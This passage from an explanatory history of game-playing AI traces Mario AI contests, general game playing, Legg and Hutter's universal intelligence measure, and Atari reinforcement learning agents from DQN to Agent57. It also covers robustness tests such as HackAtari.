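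### Every level cleared

The agent cleared all 40 levels, and its video got about a million views. Togelius and colleagues describe a Mario who always ran and left each platform at the last pixel. The video also scared off some competitors, including a man who quit after seeing it, about an hour after he had downloaded the software.

After the video reached the front page of Reddit, some Reddit users tried to copy the approach. Boyer (2009), in *A BETTER MARIO BUILT*, reported that Baumgarten won by "barely scraping ahead of second place". Baumgarten credited "some cunning optimizations and exploitation of the winning condition", in Business Insider's *Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'*. Once an agent finishes every level, it can't gain more distance, so small differences in the tie-breakers matter.

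Some competitors entered programs that learned, using neural networks or evolutionary methods, but Togelius and colleagues say that none of these performed "remotely as well" as the ones that searched. The organisers had expected the learning programs to do better than the search programs. Togelius told Business Insider that the organisers were "a bit dismayed", because they hadn't thought anyone would crack the game so quickly.

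The game was easy for the agent mainly because the forward model was nearly perfect. The game had no randomness and the model copied its physics accurately, so a jump that worked in the simulation also worked in play. A person has to judge whether Mario will clear a gap, whereas the agent could simulate the jump many times and then play a version that had succeeded. Progress was also simple to estimate, since going right was almost always correct. The programs in the original Ms. Pac-Man contest had neither advantage, because they had to guess where partly random ghosts would go and couldn't just head in one direction.

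The result is therefore weak evidence about whether search is better than learning in general. Baumgarten gave his agent the laws of the game, while a learning agent had to discover their effects through play. When another competitor asked what would happen if Mario's speed or jump height changed, Baumgarten replied that his agent would get into trouble and that learning methods excel in such cases. The contest never altered the game, so it didn't reward agents for being able to adapt to such changes.

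The winner later joined the organisers in writing up the event, as Togelius, Karakovskiy and Baumgarten (2010), in *The 2009 Mario AI Competition*.

### Dead ends

For 2010 the organisers wanted levels that would separate the best agents. They had noticed that no existing agent could cope with dead ends. In the new levels, the route sometimes splits and one branch is blocked. The agent can't tell in advance which one, and if it chooses wrongly, it has to go back and take the other.

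A* would find the open route if it had unlimited time, but 40 milliseconds is not enough. Suppose the computer can simulate 1,000 frames of the game in that time. Trying all 12 button combinations takes 12 simulations for the first frame, 144 for the second and 1,728 for the third. A search with no guidance therefore can't look even three frames, or about an eighth of a second, ahead.

The estimate solves that problem on an open level. Running right is usually good there, so the agent can extend one promising path and try the 12 combinations at each step. Looking 50 frames, or two seconds, ahead takes only about 600 simulations.

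Suppose Mario has entered a dead end and reached the wall, 30 frames from the fork. A* ranks each plan by the time spent so far plus the estimated time remaining, and the estimate doesn't account for the wall. Each frame of running back adds one frame to the time spent and about one more to the time remaining. By the time Mario gets back to the fork, the plan looks roughly 60 frames worse than it did at the wall. A* will first examine every plan that looks better than that, such as waiting at the wall or jumping against it with every possible timing.

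Even if only two of the 12 combinations made a difference there, there would be 2³⁰, or more than a billion, different 30-frame plans. At 1,000 simulations per 40 milliseconds, simulating just the last frame of each plan would take about 12 hours. Penalising near-repeats, as Baumgarten's agent does, avoids much of this work, but not enough. Togelius and colleagues report that all the purely search-based agents did worse in 2010 than such agents had the year before.

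The simulator was as good as it had been in 2009, and the buttons had the same effects. The agent fails at dead ends because its estimate leads it the wrong way, and because the part of the level that would show whether a path is blocked may be out of view.

### REALM

Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon of the University of Southern Maine won in 2010 with REALM, an agent that uses a set of rules to choose a goal for Mario based on his current situation, and A* to find the button presses to achieve it. For example, a rule might send Mario after a nearby power-up when no enemy is close. Bojarski and Congdon used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the rules before the contest, then froze them, so the agent did not learn while it was being scored.

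A nearer goal makes the search easier, because reaching a particular block may take a dozen frames of planning, while finding a way out of a dead end may take hundreds. Claessens, a student at Maastricht University, similarly used an A* agent whose goal changes during play and is not always the end of the level.

Much of the strength of REALM's second version, though, came from improvements to the actions that its designers had programmed by hand, rather than from evolution. A course wiki at the German university TU Berlin says that further attempts to improve the evolved rules brought no noticeable gain. In the designers' own tests, which had no dead ends, the older A* agent still played clearly better. REALM made more mistakes and timed its jumps less exactly, but it won because it coped better with the new levels. Neither REALM nor any of the other eight entries cleared all of them.

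### Ten thousand tries at one level

The organisers created the learning track because agents that learned during play had done badly in 2009. Each program played the same level 10,000 times, and its score came from the 10,001st attempt. The organisers reasoned that a good player should be able to finish a level at first sight, but that finishing it in the shortest time with the highest score usually requires knowing it in advance.

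A version of REALM that kept evolving its rules during the 10,000 attempts won the only official contest. There were only four entries, so the result is weak evidence about which learning methods are best. The scored attempt is also on the practice level, so an agent could do well by memorising a route rather than learning to play better. Replaying stored moves would work perfectly in a game with no randomness, as it did for the agent that reached 999,990 points in Ms. Pac-Man. Scoring agents on a new level would have tested whether practice had improved their play more generally.

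### Playing like a person

Baumgarten's agent played superbly but nothing like a human. This can be a fault for games companies, which often care more about computer-controlled characters behaving believably than about them winning. In the Turing Test track, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, entrants tried to build agents that people would take for human players.

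For *The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship*, Shaker, Togelius and colleagues (2013) recorded three programs and two people, an expert and a novice, each playing three short levels. On a website, 73 judges watched randomly chosen pairs of these videos and said which player seemed more human-like. They could also answer "both equally" or "none of them".

| Player | Times shown | Times chosen as more human-like | Share |
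|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| VLS | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| Expert human | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| TomAgent | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| WSU-Mario-CAT | 65 | 6 | 9% |

The winner, VLS, simulates forces around Mario. Coins, blocks and the way to the right attract him, enemies and gaps repel him, and he moves to the nearby position with the strongest overall pull. Its makers adjusted these forces after 30 people compared the program's play with a recording of a person, trait by trait. The adjustments made the program keep almost twice as far from the edge of a gap, whereas Baumgarten's agent would jump from the last pixel.

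The judges said which of two players seemed more human, not whether either one was human. To compare players that had appeared different numbers of times, the organisers divided each player's share by the sum of all five shares. VLS scored 0.50 / 1.94, or about 26%. An average player would get 20%, and even the novice human got only 31%. Togelius and colleagues later misread VLS's score, writing that it had convinced 26% of spectators that it was human.

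VLS did slightly better than the human expert, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only one person represented each level of human skill, so the ranking of the two people may reflect their personal styles. WSU-Mario-CAT, a neural network trained mainly to finish levels, did significantly worse than every other player. It spent a lot of time running right and often ducked for no reason. Shaker and colleagues noticed that people, unlike the programs, sometimes stand still as if to think.

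In the fourth track, described in *The 2010 Mario AI championship level generation track* (2011), entrants submitted programs that designed levels to suit an individual player, and human players chose between the results.

### What became of the software

The gameplay and learning tracks received too few entries for an official result in 2011 or 2012. This puzzled the organisers, because researchers published plenty of work using the same software and dozens of university courses used it for assignments. The software was free, ran quickly and needed no other programs. The organisers had wanted anyone who could program in Java to be able to get an agent running within five minutes.

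The organisers mostly blamed themselves. Nobody kept a central record of results, and people were unsure which version of the software and which settings each contest had used. The organisers thought the Ms. Pac-Man contest had done better, with a website that tested programs automatically and an up-to-date league table. Without such a record, researchers could publish Mario scores that others couldn't compare with their own. The organisers still considered REALM the best player when they wrote their overview, but few programs had challenged it under the same conditions.

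For 2013 the organizers planned a relaunch as the Platformer AI Competition, with graphics from the open-source game SuperTux to avoid problems over Nintendo's ownership of Mario. They planned to start with human-like play and level generation, which they now considered the more promising research problems. Researchers were already working on both. For example, *Imitating human playing styles in Super Mario Bros*, by Ortega, Shaker and colleagues, compared ways to make a program imitate a particular person's play.

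A new version of the software, released in 2019, includes a ready-made forward model, thousands of generated levels and reconstructions of 15 of Nintendo's own levels. It also includes Baumgarten's A* agent, which is now also used with level generators. In the basic set-up that Ecosyste.ms' *Mario AI Framework* describes, one program generates a level and the agent then plays it.

In 2025 Schäfer used this version to compare his reconstruction of the A* agent with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action from many partly random simulations. Each agent played 50 levels in the style of the early contests and 50 that were either Nintendo's own or similar to them. Schäfer also tested both methods with a check that stops the agent from choosing a path that ends above a gap. Without the check, a search that runs out of time while Mario is in mid-air may choose that path because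 it has got furthest, even though he is about to fall. The table gives the average distance covered as a share of the average level length.

| Agent | Contest-style levels | Nintendo-style levels |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 82% | 82% |
| A* with gap check | 93% | 87% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 93% | 81% |
| Monte Carlo tree search with gap check | 98% | 87% |

The plain A* agent did worse here than the original did in 2009, when it cleared every level. The levels were different and the agent was a reconstruction, so the two results are not directly comparable. Adding the gap check, a single simple rule, helped A* on the contest-style levels as much as switching to Monte Carlo tree search did. Small details could also make an agent much worse. When Schäfer added two techniques that had improved an earlier Monte Carlo agent, the average distance fell from 2,696 pixels to 357, perhaps because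 the original settings were unpublished and he had to guess them. Fifteen years after the organisers introduced dead ends, both kinds of search still had trouble with obstacles that required a change of plan.

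## Defining intelligence as play across many games, 2005 to 2013

Robin Baumgarten could build the physics of Super Mario Bros. into his agent because he knew which game it would play. A test can prevent this by choosing the games after the developers have finished their agents. Researchers at Stanford University began running such contests in 2005, four years before the first Mario competition. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as performance across every environment that a computer can simulate. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber then proposed a practical version that used games. Anyone who combines many games into one score has to decide how much each counts, and nobody has found a neutral way to set those weights.

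### Rules at the start of the match

*IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009) traces general game playing to Barney Pell's 1993 doctoral thesis. Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford turned the idea into a regular contest with a $10,000 prize, held at the conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. According to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007), each agent that year was to play about 80 matches over four rounds before a final.

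When a match begins, the agent receives its role, the rules of the game and two time limits, for example 90 seconds to study the rules and 30 seconds for each move. The rules are written in Game Description Language, a form of logic. Under one rule of tic-tac-toe, a square will contain an X on the next turn if it is blank now and white marks it. Other rules give the starting position, the legal moves, when the game ends and the points for each outcome, such as 100 for a win and 50 for a draw. The organisers withhold the game's name, so an agent that has played tic-tac-toe before must recognise it from the rules.

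These rules are enough for an agent to build its own forward model and search ahead. Judging an unfinished position is much harder. A chess programmer can supply a formula for that in advance, but here the agent has to work one out from rules it has just received.

The language originally couldn't express chance or hidden information, so it couldn't describe anything like Ms. Pac-Man's partly random ghosts. Schaul and colleagues add that it favours board games, and that giving agents the full rules rewards reasoning more than learning. They also found very little published theory behind the contest. In *The International General Game Playing Competition*, Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) credit the contest with renewing interest in general approaches to game playing. That seems fair, but the contest had no principle for deciding which games a general agent should play well.

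### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offered such a principle. They turned the usual informal definition of intelligence, success in many different environments, into a formula. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so every game is one. The formula adds up the agent's results over all of them:

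Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score, called its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over any randomness.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
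- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit in the program halves it.

The environments can't all be weighted equally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is the best one. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. They want a test that rewards this preference for simplicity on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

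Suppose there are only three games, with shortest programs of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. Agent A gets the full reward of 1 in the shortest game and 0 in the other two. Agent B gets 0.5 in the shortest game and 1 in the other two.

| | Game 1 (2 bits) | Game 2 (4 bits) | Game 3 (6 bits) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | about 0.20 |

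Agent A wins, although it can play only one game. With a realistic number of games, the formula usually gives such a narrow agent a low score. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple learner that only records which actions tend to bring rewards would score higher.

The formula can't serve directly as a test, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest program requires knowing which shorter candidates never finish running, and no general method can determine that. The formula also ignores thinking time, so an agent that needs a million years per move scores the same as one that makes identical moves instantly. Legg and Hutter accepted the first limitation because they were offering a definition and left the practical test for later. They considered the second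 a virtue, since people don't normally call something less intelligent because it uses more resources.

### The ranking depends on the language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose another language needs 2 bits to describe the third game and 6 bits to describe the first. The games and the agents' play are the same, but agent A now scores 1/64, or about 0.016, while agent B scores about 0.32, which is about twenty times as much.

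Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language, which they call the reference machine, can change the ranking of agents. They note that the effect is limited, because any general-purpose language can run another's programs through a translator program, so a change of language adds at most the translator's length to K. But a 4-bit difference in K changes a weight by a factor of 16, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the example, and a 100-bit translator would allow a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

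Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how serious this can be. An agent that always does nothing can earn almost the highest possible score if the language has an extremely short program for an environment that pays normal rewards as long as the agent does nothing, but pays zero forever after any other action. The language can still describe every other environment, but this one has most of the weight. A language can be chosen in the same way to favour any behaviour that a computer can carry out. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest score in a given language, can score close to the minimum in another.

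Leike and Hutter consider these languages unnatural, and nobody would choose one for a real test. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of what makes a language natural. One attempt ranked languages by how easily they simulate each other, but the calculation has no solution.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took a practical approach. They picked a simple programming language, BF, which has eight symbols, and checked whether the results made sense. They generated random BF programs and used each one as an environment. Most agents faced 10,000 of them. Random play scored zero. The other agents ranked above it in the expected order, from a program that tracked the average reward of each action, through three versions of Q-learning, to an approximation of AIXI at the top. The results changed little when Legg and Veness altered details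 of the language, such as the number of values a memory cell could hold.

This is modest evidence that a sensible choice of language gives sensible rankings, because Legg and Veness tested only one language and its close variants, and most of their agents were very simple. They still call the measure's dependence on the language perhaps its most worrying problem.

### A version that a computer can run

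Schaul and colleagues wanted to keep the idea of the formula but restrict it to games. A game in their proposal always ends, has a limited score, and comes as a text in a game description language. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that a computer can measure:

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

Here l(μ) is the length of the game's description, even if a shorter one exists, and τ(μ) is the computing time needed to run one game. If the description takes 40 bits and a game takes 1,024 steps, K is 40 + log₂(1,024) = 40 + 10 = 50. Doubling the running time adds 1 to K, as does adding one bit to the description.

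The test then draws games at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K), and averages the agent's scores. It doesn't need to weight the scores, because simple games already come up more often. In the three-game example with the original lengths, 21 draws would on average contain the first game 16 times, the second 4 times and the third once. Agent A would average 16/21, or 0.76, and agent B 13/21, or 0.62, so A would still be ahead. The organisers can stop at any point, and the estimate becomes more accurate with more draws.

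Unlike the Stanford contest, the test gives agents no rules, so they have to learn by playing. Schaul and colleagues give each agent a fixed amount of time and let it decide when to end its practice. The game then restarts, and only the average score from that point counts. An agent that never stops practising gets zero. An evolutionary method can use nearly all its time on practice, while a program that reasons without learning can skip it. If the test instead measured improvement, an agent could cheat by playing badly at first, and if it divided the reward by the time used, an agent could do well by making random moves extremely fast.

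The proposal solves the problem of calculating K, but a game's weight still depends on the language used to describe it. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in Stanford's language and six lines in Ludi, a language specialised in board games. Each extra bit in a game's description halves its weight, so tic-tac-toe would be far more likely to appear in a test based on Ludi. Schaul and colleagues accept that every such language is biased and suggest running several contests with different ones. They also suggest making a language out of an existing game. For example, Super Mario Bros. could be split into its physics, enemies, power-ups and scoring rules, which a program could recombine into new games. VGDL, a language for simple two-dimensional video games, followed in 2013.

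### Games that nobody would play

*AI GameStore* argues that Legg and Hutter's weighting puts most of the weight on games that people would never build or enjoy, since most texts that obey the rules of a game language don't describe anything a person would want to play. If so, a high score might be weak evidence of the abilities people mean by "intelligence".

Schaul and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2011, replying that every agent fails an impossible game and every reasonable agent masters a trivial one, so these games don't affect the ranking. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 games are impossible or trivial, and one agent beats another by 20 percentage points on the remaining 100. The overall gap shrinks to 2 points, but the better agent is still ahead. The reply works for such games, although running them wastes a lot of computing time. Organisers could save some of it by testing the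 games for playability first, as Schaul and colleagues also suggest.

But a random game that is neither impossible nor trivial can still depend on a skill that hardly matters elsewhere, and such games do affect the ranking. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, may have run into this problem when they tested 20 university researchers and staff against Q-learning. The players moved around small networks of 3 to 9 cells. One character left rewards behind it and another left penalties, and both repeated a randomly generated sequence of moves. Random play would average 0, and the maximum was 1. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

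Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference between it and people. They had tried 400 combinations of settings to find a good one for the program, which somewhat favoured it in the comparison. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also object that the environments did not come from a general-purpose language, so the result is better evidence against this test than against the formula. Legg and Hutter had said that people might not score very high, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses and people may be less general than they think.

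Schaul and colleagues' other argument is that complex games are so numerous that together they have substantial weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) disputes this for the original formula, where environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits (about 12 characters of ordinary computer text) almost completely determine the score. Short descriptions can produce deep games such as Go, but a clever opponent usually requires a long program. Schaul and colleagues count a built-in opponent as part of the game's description, so chess against Deep Blue would almost never come up.

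The same problem affects social skills. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, report that randomly generated characters are too simple to show much social behaviour. They discuss an alternative, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, which starts with random, mostly simple agents and lets them interact. Agents with poor rewards are more likely to drop out and be replaced, so after many rounds a newcomer faces much more capable agents. Nobody could run this process in full, so they suggest approximating it by filling the test with existing AI programs.

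*AI GameStore* proposes weighting games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. Legg and Veness had considered a similar idea, a language that would give each challenge the same probability it has in the real world. They chose BF instead, partly because such a language would be far harder to develop.

Weighting games by how likely people are to invent them works well for measuring human-like intelligence, which is the aim of *AI GameStore*. It makes strong opponents and social games common, because people like them. But it gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure that doesn't use people as the standard, and it would give little credit to an agent that excelled in environments unlike any human game. No one can calculate how likely people are to invent a particular game, so a practical test needs a substitute, such as the popular digital games that *AI GameStore* adapts,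 and these cover only some of the games people play.

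## Atari and learning from pixels, 2012 to 2026

Schaul and colleagues proposed testing agents on randomly generated games. In 2012 Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling took the simpler route of using existing commercial games. Their software, the Arcade Learning Environment, connects programs to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. By 2020 a single learning method could beat a human reference score on all 57 games that researchers normally use. The agents it produced were much narrower than the method, and later tests showed that agents of this kind often fail when someone makes a familiar game easier.

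### Many games, one joystick

Companies made more than 500 games for the Atari 2600, including shooters, puzzles and sports games. In every game, the agent sees the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and picks one of 18 actions. The joystick has nine positions, including the center, and the agent can press the button or not in each. The reward is usually the change in the score since the last frame. The console shows 60 frames per second, but software that emulates it can run up to 6,000.

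Because outside companies designed the games, researchers could not shape them to suit a favourite method. *The Arcade Learning Environment* also recommends testing generality by tuning a method on a few games, then running it once on games the researchers have not used, without changing it afterwards. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others, chosen mostly at random from a list on Wikipedia. One of their methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the rest.

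The learning methods of 2012 were weak. They beat trivial strategies, such as always pressing the same button, on only 40 of the 55 games. In Tennis the best policy was never to serve, which made it impossible to lose a point. Planning agents did much better. The software can save and restore the state of a game, so these agents could simulate the exact results of possible actions before choosing one. They beat both the learning agents and the trivial strategies on 49 games, but they took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which covered a twelfth of a second of play.

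### The deep Q-network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined Q-learning with a neural network that reads the screen. They worked at DeepMind, a London company, and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. It learns as follows:

1. The software turns the screen grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four images. A single image shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.
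2. The stack goes into a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, so it can recognise the same pattern anywhere on the screen. The network outputs one number per action, its estimate of the total future reward.
3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. At first all its actions are random. The share falls to 10% over the first million frames.
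4. The agent stores what happened (the images, the action, the reward and the next images) in a replay memory that covers the most recent million frames.
5. It draws 32 stored experiences at random and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in its estimates.

For one stored experience, the error is

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

This is the square of the Q-learning correction from the maze example. θ stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them.

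The replay memory matters because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the agent has just spent a minute on the left of the screen, learning only from that minute would distort its estimates for the right. Drawing at random from the memory mixes old and new situations and lets the agent learn from each experience several times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching the memory off made performance much worse.

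The 2015 version of the method introduced the older copy, called the target network, to keep each correction from immediately changing the targets the agent learns from. In the maze example, the agent raised its estimate for going left towards 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. In a table, that correction changes only one entry. A network uses the same weights for all situations, so the correction might also raise the estimate for the next square from 40 to 45. The target would then become 10 + 0.9 × 45 = 50.5, and the two estimates could keep pushing each other up. The agent updates the target network only after thousands of corrections, so the target stays fixed between updates.

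In 2013 the team tested DQN on seven games, using the same settings for all but Space Invaders. There the agent chose an action every three frames instead of every four, because the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible to it at four-frame intervals. DQN beat an expert human on Breakout, Enduro and Pong but was far behind on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed the gap to those games requiring strategies that play out over a longer time.

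### Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge

The 2015 version played 49 games and made the method famous, but its results varied enormously. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives these scores for DQN when it started from points in games played by people:

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.6 | 27.9 | 303.9 | 1,149% |
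| Ms. Pac-Man | 197.8 | 15,375 | 763.5 | 3.7% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 25 | 4,182 | 50 | 0.6% |

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Everything that matters is on the screen. Points come soon after a good move, so even random play regularly earns some reward to learn from.

Ms. Pac-Man also gives frequent rewards, but DQN's training ignored their size. Scores differ so much between games that Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, which let them use the same learning rate for every game. A ghost worth 1,600 points therefore counted the same as a pill worth 10. This probably hurt DQN a lot in Ms. Pac-Man, where most of the points come from ghosts, because the agent had little reason to lure them together before eating a power pill.

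In Montezuma's Revenge the player explores an underground building full of ladders, ropes and skulls. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that getting the first key takes about 70 correct decisions. Until then the score stays at zero. Even if only two actions mattered at each decision, there would be 2⁷⁰ possible sequences, or more than 10²¹. DQN explores by acting at random, so it almost never reaches the key. Its estimates of future reward start near zero, and Q-learning keeps them there because almost all of its experience contains no reward.

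### MuZero learns its own forward model

Search had done well on Atari when it could use the real game as a forward model, to see what each action would lead to, but outside a simulator an agent rarely has such a model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero, an agent that learns a forward model from play and uses it to search.

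Earlier systems had mostly tried to predict the next screen, which takes a lot of computation, some of it on details that don't affect the game. MuZero predicts only what its search needs. One part of its network converts recent frames and actions into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The last part estimates how good a hidden state is and which actions look promising. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the screen. In training, the agent predicts five steps along a recorded game and adjusts all three parts together, so that their predictions fit the actual rewards and the results of its searches.

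MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 50 simulations inside this model before each decision. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed. This took 12 hours because many copies of the game ran in parallel. Its median human-normalised score over the 57 games was 2,041%.

MuZero scored 243,401 points on Ms. Pac-Man. DeepMind also trained a version on that game that used Q-learning without search, and it learned more slowly and levelled off at a far lower score. Search seems to have helped mainly during training, by giving the network better moves to learn from. Once trained, MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, and using more than about 100 added nothing. But search didn't solve the problem of games where the agent never finds a reward to learn from, and MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

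### Agent57 chooses how much to explore

A few months later, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, also at DeepMind, concentrated on the games where other agents failed. Their agent builds on an earlier one, Never Give Up, which pays itself for curiosity:

total reward = points + β × novelty

The novelty term is high when the screen looks unlike those the agent has seen in the current game and in its training so far. This gives the agent a reward to learn from in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, long before it reaches the key. But the term can also make the agent play worse. In Surround, catching the opponent ends the round, so an agent rewarded for seeing new screens may wander around instead.

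Different games need different amounts of curiosity and different values of the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away counts for about 0.004% of its value. With γ = 0.9999, it counts for about 90%. Skiing needs the higher value because the penalties for missed gates appear only at the end of the run. An earlier agent with γ fixed at 0.9999 beat the human reference on Skiing but became unstable on other games.

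Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies with different combinations of curiosity and discount, and a controller picks one at the start of each game. The controller uses a version of the rule that guides Monte Carlo tree search, favouring policies that have recently scored well while still trying the others. On some games it begins with policies that favour exploration and short-term reward, and later moves to ones that favour long-term score.

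Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. It passed that mark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames. The last was Skiing, which took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. The reported scores are the highest averages the agent reached during training, so they somewhat overstate its performance on games where its results fluctuated. On Ms. Pac-Man it scored 63,994, about a quarter of MuZero's total, and its median over all the games was also slightly lower than MuZero's.

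Later agents needed far less practice. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), an agent called MEME scored 41,049 on Alien after 200 million frames. Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion frames, and the human reference score is 7,128.

### One method, many separate players

The 57 results belong to 57 separately trained networks. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that DQN used the same network design and training procedure on every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. (Other researchers have trained single networks on many Atari games at once.)

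DQN and its successors are still an advance on the Ms. Pac-Man and Mario agents, whose designers had to tell them about ghosts or supply the physics. DQN learned from pixels and the score alone, and its designers did not rewrite it for Breakout.

But the evidence that the methods would work on other games is weaker than it looks, because researchers stopped reserving separate games for testing. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues picked ten particularly hard games and measured each improvement to Agent57 on them. That is a sensible way to find and fix weaknesses, but the same games then counted towards the final result. Bellemare's original plan would have required testing on a fresh set of games.

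### Memorised routes and sticky actions

The Atari software is deterministic, so replaying recorded moves was enough for Maluuba's agent to reach 999,990 points in Ms. Pac-Man. Mnih and colleagues describe earlier agents, trained by neuroevolution, that found fixed sequences of moves exploiting design flaws in several games. They thought such sequences would probably fail after a small random disturbance.

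Researchers tried several remedies, which made their results hard to compare. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) shows how much their testing methods had come to differ. Sticky actions became the standard remedy. Each time the agent chooses an action, the software has a 25% chance of repeating the previous one instead. On a route with 70 changes of direction, about 17 would come late, so an agent has to watch the screen and correct itself.

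Schrittwieser and colleagues used older safeguards against memorised play. In one test, MuZero waited up to 30 frames before taking control, and in another it started from points in games played by people. Its Ms. Pac-Man score was 243,401 in the first test and 230,650 in the second, and such a small drop is good evidence that it had not memorised a route. Its Q*bert score fell from 72,276 to 39,302, which could be a sign of memorised play, although a game already in progress may also have fewer points left to win.

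### Which human?

The human reference scores are a bigger problem than determinism for the claim that agents are "superhuman". In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played an Atari game and averaged 156 points on Seaquest. A year later, Mnih and colleagues used an expert who scored 28,010 after about two hours' practice on each game. DQN's 1,705 points are about 3,300% of human level when measured against the beginner and 6% when measured against the expert.

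The human reference score can differ even within one paper. MuZero's two Ms. Pac-Man scores differ by about 5%, but they come to 3,659% and 1,518% of human level because the human score was 6,952 in one test and 15,375 in the other. On Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play scores −18.6 and the human reference is −16.4. These scores set 0% and 100% on the scale and are only about two points apart, so MuZero's score of 23.9 becomes 1,976%.

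Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human reference scores may understate what people can do, and treat them as a mark of reasonable performance, which is a fair way to read the 57-game result. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero reached 91% of the best human score for the Atari version, and Agent57 reached 24%.

### Agents that fail at easier games

A person who can play Pong can also play it against a lazier opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests whether AI agents can too. Its software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, which it creates by overwriting values in the console's memory while the games run. It can stop the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo.

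In ordinary Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to use it. They play worse when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves, even though the ball is as visible as before. Standard methods for showing which parts of the image influence a network had not exposed this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

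The team tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every kind did significantly worse than on the originals. They also recruited about 130 people online, who practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. This part covered 15 games:

| Players | Result on the altered games |
|---|---|
| People | clearly better on 13 of 15 games |
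| IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents | lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 |
| Other pixel-based agents | larger losses still |
| SCoBots, which receive a list of objects and use decision trees | lost less than 30% on 9 of 15 |

The people did slightly worse on the modified Bank Heist, which adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse on the modified Ms. Pac-Man, which has a different maze. A new maze isn't obviously easier, so Ms. Pac-Man doesn't really test simplification. The agents' performance dropped more than the people's there too.

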